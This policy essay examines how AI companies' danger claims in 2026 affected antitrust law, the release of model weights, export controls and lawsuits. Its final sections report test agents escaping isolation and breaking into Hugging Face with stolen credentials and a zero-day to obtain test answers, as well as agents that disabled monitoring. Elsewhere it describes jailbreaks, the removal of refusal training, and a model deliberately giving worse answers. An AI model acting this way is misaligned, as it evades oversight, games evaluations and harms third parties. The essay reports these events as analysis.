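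Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, questioned whether spending billions on a race for the most capable model was the best way to attract customers. If every company spent less, all of them might make more money. That gain would come from competing less with one another and wouldn't require burdening start-ups.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four paying AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on September 18. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accused the companies of agreeing to slow their products' improvement, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The four want to represent other subscribers across the United States.

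The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on executives' public statements. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake, so the plaintiffs could win even if every warning were true.

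The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that a joint pause might be condemned automatically. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

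Felstead found that a pause becomes legally riskier as it becomes more credible. A company that stops on its own has made no agreement, but its rivals may carry on. Companies could each sign a contract with a shared auditor that decides when they must stop, which is easier to defend but might still look like coordination. A formal agreement with inspections and penalties would be the most reliable kind of pause and the easiest for plaintiffs to attack. A company could therefore make a binding commitment to persuade outsiders that it means its warning, and that commitment can also be evidence against it in court.

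The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. US law generally protects such requests even when a company makes them to hurt competitors. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. Felstead notes that if Congress ordered developers to stop at certain danger levels, obeying would not be a conspiracy. AI companies therefore have a legal reason to ask for a statute, whether they want to reduce a danger or to burden a rival.

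### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

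The complaint uses both executives' positions against them, presenting Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. But a company might ask for a waiver because it wants to obey the law, and Altman may have meant only work that was already legal. Neither statement shows that the companies agreed to restrict output.

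Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This goes further than the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei described in public. Politicians were hostile to the request. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to structure the safety talks.

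Lawyers were less worried that existing law would prevent safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller wrote that companies had more room to cooperate than the dispute suggested. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, such as advance letters on whether a particular plan would lead to a lawsuit. One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition.

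These answers weaken the case for a broad exemption, but they don't show that Amodei's request was insincere. Felstead also opposed a general exemption but thought real and perceived legal uncertainty was discouraging useful cooperation. A company facing years of lawsuits and triple damages might want written permission even if its lawyers expected to win.

### How well the capture theory fits

The theory explains some proposals much better than others. It fits the antitrust waiver fairly well, because permission to coordinate could reduce competition among the companies that asked for it. It also fits limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei and Heck both supported. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and the limits would make it harder for some of its rivals to train models. Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for war and repression, and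 many people with no stake in Anthropic share that concern.

The testing proposal is a weaker example of a rule that burdens rivals. Start-ups under the size limits wouldn't have to comply, so it would do little to raise their costs. The other companies it covers include Google and OpenAI, which can afford testing about as easily as Anthropic can. Anthropic might gain over a large competitor that had spent less on safety, but it would also risk fines based on its worldwide revenue and officials blocking its most profitable product. The US government had already shown in June that the risk of blocking was real, when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

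President Trump raised another difficulty with the theory when he asked why AI leaders wanted regulation that he thought could bankrupt them. They may have expected weaker rules than they proposed. A company risks little by asking for a strict law that Congress is unlikely to pass. Anthropic promised substantial financial support for its proposals, which makes them more than talk, but it can still bargain over the details of any bill.

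The history of lobbying is evidence against the simple theory that all large AI companies use fear to get regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even though it might have protected them from smaller rivals, and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it. Each company could plausibly be supporting only the rules that cost it less than its competitors, but this version of the theory predicts very little unless someone estimates those costs before the companies take sides. Otherwise both support and opposition count as evidence of self-interest.

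The warnings also had not produced a friendly regulator by the autumn. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) cites an anonymous senior official who said the FTC was investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is better evidence about the results of the warnings than about the companies' motives, because the companies could have sought favorable regulation and failed to get it.

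A rule that favors large companies may still be worth having. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably find it easier than family businesses to comply with regulation, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. He argues that the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. Similarly, if mandatory AI testing would prevent serious attacks, the public might reasonably accept somewhat less competition, and legislators could limit that loss by exempting small developers or paying for their tests.

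## Danger claims as a reason to withhold weights or access

A developer can limit competition without a new law by withholding its own model from others, and a danger finding gives it a reason to do so. Critics find that reason hard to dismiss because withholding a model does prevent some kinds of harm.

### Where safety and profit agree

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, even if people retrain the model to answer harmful requests. If it sells access through its own servers instead, it can still improve its safeguards and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the hackers it labeled GTG-1002.

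Keeping the weights private also protects the developer's income. Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens to run and the developer charges $15. If the weights were public, another company could offer the same model for $4 without paying to train it. Keeping the weights private also lets the developer decide who may test the model and how.

| Who can use the model | How the developer can limit misuse | What competitors can do | What outsiders can test |
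|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, because the weights are public | It can do almost nothing after release | Sell the same model more cheaply, or build on it | Anything they can afford to run |
| Any customer, through the developer's servers | Monitor use, block requests and ban users | Train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation | Whatever the safeguards and contract allow |
| Selected customers | The same, and choose the users | Learn little beyond what those customers reveal | Only what the chosen users test and publish |
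| The developer's own staff | Control its own use and guard against theft | Learn almost nothing | Only what the developer permits |

Safety and profit motives overlap most in the decision to withhold a model's weights. A company that sells access to a model usually earns more by keeping the weights private, so it would probably withhold them even if the model were harmless. Refusing to sell access normally loses revenue, so the same danger claim is better evidence of sincerity when a company gives it as a reason to withhold access than as a reason to withhold weights.

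### What a release adds, and for how long

Releasing a dangerous model adds little danger if attackers can already download one that is just as capable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, therefore compares a model's harmful abilities with those of existing technology to assess its marginal risk, meaning the risk its release would add.

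The test also has to account for time. Suppose 100 criminal groups can carry out a certain attack with the models they have, and a new open model would raise that number to 130. If another company is going to publish an equally good model in five months anyway, the release adds 30 groups for five months. Defenders could use those months to fix their software.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In late September, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had similarly strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. By their account, the restriction had given defenders a head start of about five months, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The head start only helped where someone also fixed the flaws.

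Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. That assessment supports the concern but doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 equaled Mythos.

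Zhipu had itself delayed publishing the weights, citing safety. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese developer had publicly done this before. During such a delay, a company can also sell access without competition from other hosts, so Zhipu's motives are as hard to separate as Anthropic's.

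Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in the added-risk test. Suppose developers ignore any increase of less than 5 points on a hacking test. Ten releases that each add 4 points would raise the best score among freely available models by 40 points, and each release would pass. Developers therefore also have to ask how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Forecasts of what rivals will do cause a related problem, because two companies that each expect the other to publish may both decide that publishing adds no risk.

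### OpenAI's explanations for becoming less open

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's founding, its research chief, Ilya Sutskever, argued for eventual secrecy in an email about an article on AI that improves very suddenly. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, replied "Yup", according to the emails reproduced by Internal Tech Emails.

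OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in response to a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission. The main text of its post quotes Sutskever's remark that it was fine not to share the science, but leaves out the rest of his sentence. VentureBeat reports that he went on to say that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

The email contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and it says it did not decide to create a for-profit company until late 2017. The safety argument for secrecy came before the commercial one, which suggests that Sutskever believed it. But he regarded openness partly as a way to attract staff, and he expected OpenAI to give it up later.

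OpenAI already had a product to protect when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, training data or methods, but does not indicate which reason mattered more.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a reporter that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding research (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He expected this to change as models improved, and said that OpenAI had been wrong to favor openness. The next month he told a Stanford audience that it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models, but that current capability was not that high (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). He acknowledged that openness would keep power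 from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret mainly for commercial reasons. It also gave a safety reason, which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, thought would matter more later. Readers of the technical report could easily have given safety too much weight, although OpenAI did not lie. The secrecy also hurt safety. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told James Vincent of The Verge that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail, just as they would want to know whether a self-driving car had ever trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that more outside study would be good.

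### Meta hesitates over open weights

Meta earned most of its money from advertising, so it had less reason than OpenAI to keep its weights closed, and for years it published the weights of its Llama models. But in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less.

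Zuckerberg was making a forecast about future systems, so readers had no test result to check. A year later, when models were far more capable, he again argued for an open-source approach and said advanced AI should be "broadly distributed", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). If danger had been the main reason for his earlier caution, he would probably have become more cautious. He could reply that he had only promised to choose carefully, but that promise is vague enough to allow almost any later decision.

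### OpenAI tests a model it wants to give away

OpenAI, by contrast, published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. It had commercial reasons to do so, because a company gains less from charging for a model when customers can download a good alternative. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model the previous winter, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported.

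Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

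The biology training helped the altered gpt-oss model considerably, but it still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's internal biology benchmarks. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. In outside tests that OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what attackers could do in biology.

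The hacking training made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker on a live network would probably be noticed long before making that many attempts.

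The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had a reason to find the model safe. Some of its choices worked against that interest, such as not giving the competing open models the same dangerous training, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But the training dataset was small and included no real zero-days, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model.

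These tests went well beyond what OpenAI did in 2019, when it withheld GPT-2 without measuring how much the model would add to the capabilities already available. A company that cites danger to justify keeping weights closed could publish the same kind of comparison. The release also had a commercial cost for OpenAI, since gpt-oss performed about as well on general tests as o4-mini, a model OpenAI was selling.

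### Other explanations for restricting Mythos

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time. Outsiders have suggested three other reasons, and Anthropic could have had all of them.

The best-documented alternative reason to withhold a model is a shortage of computing power. Each answer from an AI model uses expensive chips, so heavy use can be a problem. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes the analyst Doug O'Laughlin, who observed that AI has brought marginal costs back to an internet business that had assumed they were gone. According to The Information, Anthropic wrote in a draft post that leaked before the announcement that Mythos was "very expensive" to serve and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release".

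Anthropic was also struggling to serve the customers it had. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos might be the best overall AI model for cybersecurity* that Anthropic's models had been available 98.4% of the time over the previous 90 days, which means nearly 12 hours of outages a month. OpenAI's service for programmers was available 99.99% of the time. According to AI Directory, Bruce Schneier told the Financial Times that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to share Mythos more widely.

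Because of the shortage, Anthropic would probably have limited Mythos in April even if the model had been harmless. But Anthropic could have limited demand by raising the price, and the shortage doesn't explain why it gave the model to people who defend software, or why it put safeguards on Fable 5, the public version it released in June. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but passed some hacking, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

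The main evidence for the second explanation, protection against copying, is that Fable 5 also diverted requests that looked like distillation. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the model gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building advanced AI. Anthropic had publicly accused Chinese companies of trying to copy its models, and AIChief cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was working with Google and OpenAI to block such attempts.

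Anthropic cared about copying, but that doesn't show it withheld Mythos in April for that reason. It offered Fable 5 to the public two months later, which gave copiers another chance. Copying is also a safety problem, since a competitor can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards.

The third explanation is that Anthropic wanted something exclusive to sell to large companies. AIChief argues that selective releases help developers set their business products apart. The evidence is circumstantial. Many of the first users might later become paying customers, but the open-source groups among them had little to spend. Anthropic also gave up much of the exclusivity when it released Fable 5.

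Anthropic attributed the June release to greater confidence in its safeguards. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. Stratechery accepted that the cautious start was justified, but reported that users had apparently got around the safeguards soon after the release. The timing is equally consistent with better safeguards, more computing power and a wish to impress investors.

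### Why outsiders couldn't fully test Fable 5

Fable 5's safeguards also kept outside evaluators from measuring what the model could do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic screened every prompt for questions about hacking, biology, chemistry, or building AI. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts instead of Fable. The programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model they had tested. Programmers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal for flagged prompts unless they had asked for Opus 4.8 as a substitute.

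Vals AI, which tests commercial models, calculated its scores with and without answers from Opus 4.8, an older model, to the questions Fable refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with those answers and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 had evidently supplied correct answers to more than a third of the questions.

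Other evaluators had similar trouble:

- Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of them. On the tasks it completed itself, it passed 22.8%, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 23.8%.
- The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official test at all. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions.

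These obstacles had little effect on most general scores. They mattered most for tests of dangerous capabilities. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and hacking questions. The safeguards therefore blocked the questions an evaluator would ask to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's hacking skill, and a refusal shows only that a safeguard works, not how capable the model is.

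Anthropic could have reduced the problem by giving more independent evaluators a version without the filters and promising not to keep their questions. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview directly, but Anthropic chose who got such access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated both models in September to address complaints about excessive refusals and data sharing, among other things.

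### The House chairmen and Chinese open models

If American companies keep their best models closed, customers can still download Chinese ones. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones.

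The chairmen's examples show how much revenue open weights can take from a company that sells access. Airbnb used customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash used 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers. Both ran the models in the United States, which greatly reduced the risk of sending customers' data to China.

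The chairmen also warned about hacking. They wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing, and cited an American developer's finding that the model was comparable to Mythos Preview. They didn't name the developer, but the description matches Anthropic's post, so this part of their warning apparently relied on a competitor's assessment. They added that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in hacking, although the gap in their own example was about five months.

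They also had an example of harm. Attackers had broken into several large South Korean banks that autumn, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Nobody can withdraw that model now. But the case doesn't show how much the model helped, because the attackers might have succeeded with a different one.

Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if customers had to stop using Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommended barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yet they also wanted the United States to develop its own open models, which would compete with those companies' products on price. They objected to China's control of the technology more than to open weights.

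### Models that stay inside the company

Four days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people had described the debate to her. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for their own use.

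A company that kept a model internal would lose sales but could still profit from the model. Its engineers could use the model to write code and build the next one, and the company could sell products made with the model without giving customers direct access. Anthropic staff already used an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for programming and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trained experimental models that it didn't intend to release, so an unreleased model isn't necessarily one its maker considers too dangerous.

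The employees' warning is hard to explain as advertising because they spoke anonymously, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release the models anyway. They thought the companies would make more money by selling access than by withholding it.

Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began during training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models, a recent example of Anthropic's point about internal use.

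## What a danger claim costs the company that makes it

A company that withholds a model can't control how other people respond to its reasons. Officials may restrict the product, and plaintiffs may quote the warning in court. A false alarm is profitable when B > K + qL, where B is the company's gain from the claim, K is the cost of the restrictions that go with it, and qL is the expected loss from being exposed. Some of the largest costs in 2026 came from people who believed a claim, and an honest company bears those too.

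### The export directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its restricted Mythos 5 model, on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

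The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without government approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison's (2026) *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* includes the log of a script that tried the model about once a minute and got its first error at 9:59 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

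Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The White House suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

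Officials had also been uneasy before Fable came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to its list of approved Mythos users, including a South Korean telecom company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch.

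### Anthropic plays down the danger

In April, Anthropic had said publicly that a model of this kind was too dangerous to release. It now had to persuade the government that a jailbreak of Fable 5 was not serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the directive a misunderstanding and said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

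On June 30, Anthropic reported test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) showing that weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

Stanislav Fort of AISLE had made much the same argument against Anthropic in April, when he tested small models on flaws Mythos had found. The argument suits Anthropic's purpose better than his, because the company was trying to show how much this jailbreak had unlocked, not how capable Mythos was.

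The company's two positions are compatible if the safeguards work. In the same June post, it wrote that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts, and that Fable offered attackers no such advantage. But it also said that probably no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak. An official who believed the claim about Mythos 5 therefore had some reason to worry about even a small jailbreak.

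Outside specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

### How access returned

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, after just over 18 days.

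Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales. The losses were probably modest, because Fable was three days old when it became unavailable and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. At the company's third-quarter sales rate of about $185 million a day, losing 1% of sales for 18 days would have cost about $33 million.

The conditions for the models' return lasted longer than the outage:

- Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about restricted coding and refusals of basic biology questions.
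- It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards.
- It promised staff and computing power for government testing and research.

The dispute also came at a bad time for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that investors would have to consider the risk of the government turning off the company's models again. Anthropic went public in November at a much higher valuation, so any damage to its standing with investors was small or temporary.

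### How far Anthropic's warnings contributed

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote in a post that the company had described its product as a munition until a government believed it. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," he added (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

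The best evidence for this view comes from an administration official, who told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had done more than anyone to tell officials how high that bar was. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos largely because of the threat to the financial system, which Amodei had also warned about. David Sacks used the company's words against it more directly. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that keeping Fable on sale was inconsistent with this.

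The warnings alone did not prompt the directive. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the June 9 launch and that the government had not objected. Officials acted only after Amazon's report and Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the directive would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access.

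Politics may also have contributed to the directive, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* says the company's marketing may have helped prompt the directive but is only part of the explanation. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes were a factor.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's warnings made officials ready to treat a minor finding as a major one. The government never published technical evidence for its directive. On June 18, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department asking for the factual basis of the alleged risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the directive stood on "very shaky legal ground", but it had deprived Anthropic of its best product within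 hours.

### OpenAI delays Astra

Most of the burden on OpenAI came from its own rules. Its rules for Critical models apply during development, so the company had to act as soon as it suspected that Astra was one, even though its claim was as vague as "cannot rule out."

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced | What it was still holding back |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
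| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in training its latest models for release | Its largest planned training run, and many other uses of Astra |
| August 28 | Restarted the large training run | Some smaller experimental runs |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and said a release was coming soon | Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, from all but a small group of testers |

OpenAI based the September rating on several tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored 57.2%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have learned about the flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary account. These targets match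 the Critical definition much more closely than the undefended networks on which the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos.

OpenAI never said when it would otherwise have released GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can only estimate the delay. A delay of two to six weeks by September 1 fits the known facts, with perhaps a little more before the release. Two weeks is the only pause whose length OpenAI stated, and about six weeks passed between July 21, when it announced the Hugging Face break-in, and the September rating. Astra was still unreleased on September 1, 25 days after the first warning. Anthropic included it in a comparison published on November 9, so the release came at most 94 days after that warning. Ordinary testing would have taken up part of that time anyway.

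Not all of this resulted from the danger claim. OpenAI attributed the training pause to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, and it would have had to repair its security even if it had said nothing about the new model. The August 7 announcement did bring one separate expense, because OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, not just training and tests. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Monitoring $100 million of such work would therefore cost about $20 million. The company also wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

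The restrictions had drawbacks for customers too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that the limits would keep some businesses and agencies from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

That August, Anthropic said its safeguards were good enough that its most capable models did not need a pause, so OpenAI was slowing down while its closest rival carried on. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, but Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of its researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

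OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it was delaying its Astra model, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. No export directive followed, possibly because OpenAI held the model back before anyone asked, though it also had better relations with the White House than Anthropic did.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Testing for danger can do harm. In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running them without the safeguards it uses for customers, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

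According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a security test. METR, which investigated the agents' behavior, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved and that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attack.

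Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, after a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and filed a suit against only OpenAI on November 16. A coalition of 15 states had already demanded answers about the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

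A company's own danger claims can help a plaintiff show that harm was foreseeable. OpenAI had been treating its models as High in hacking ability since February, so it would struggle to argue that a break-in by one of them was unforeseeable. Bonta also cited reports in which OpenAI admitted that internal agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models were harder to supervise. If OpenAI had published less, Bonta might have had less evidence to cite.

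Yet the suit mainly accuses OpenAI of saying too little. The company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. If he wins on that point, hiding danger will become more expensive, which will make disclosing it look safer by comparison.

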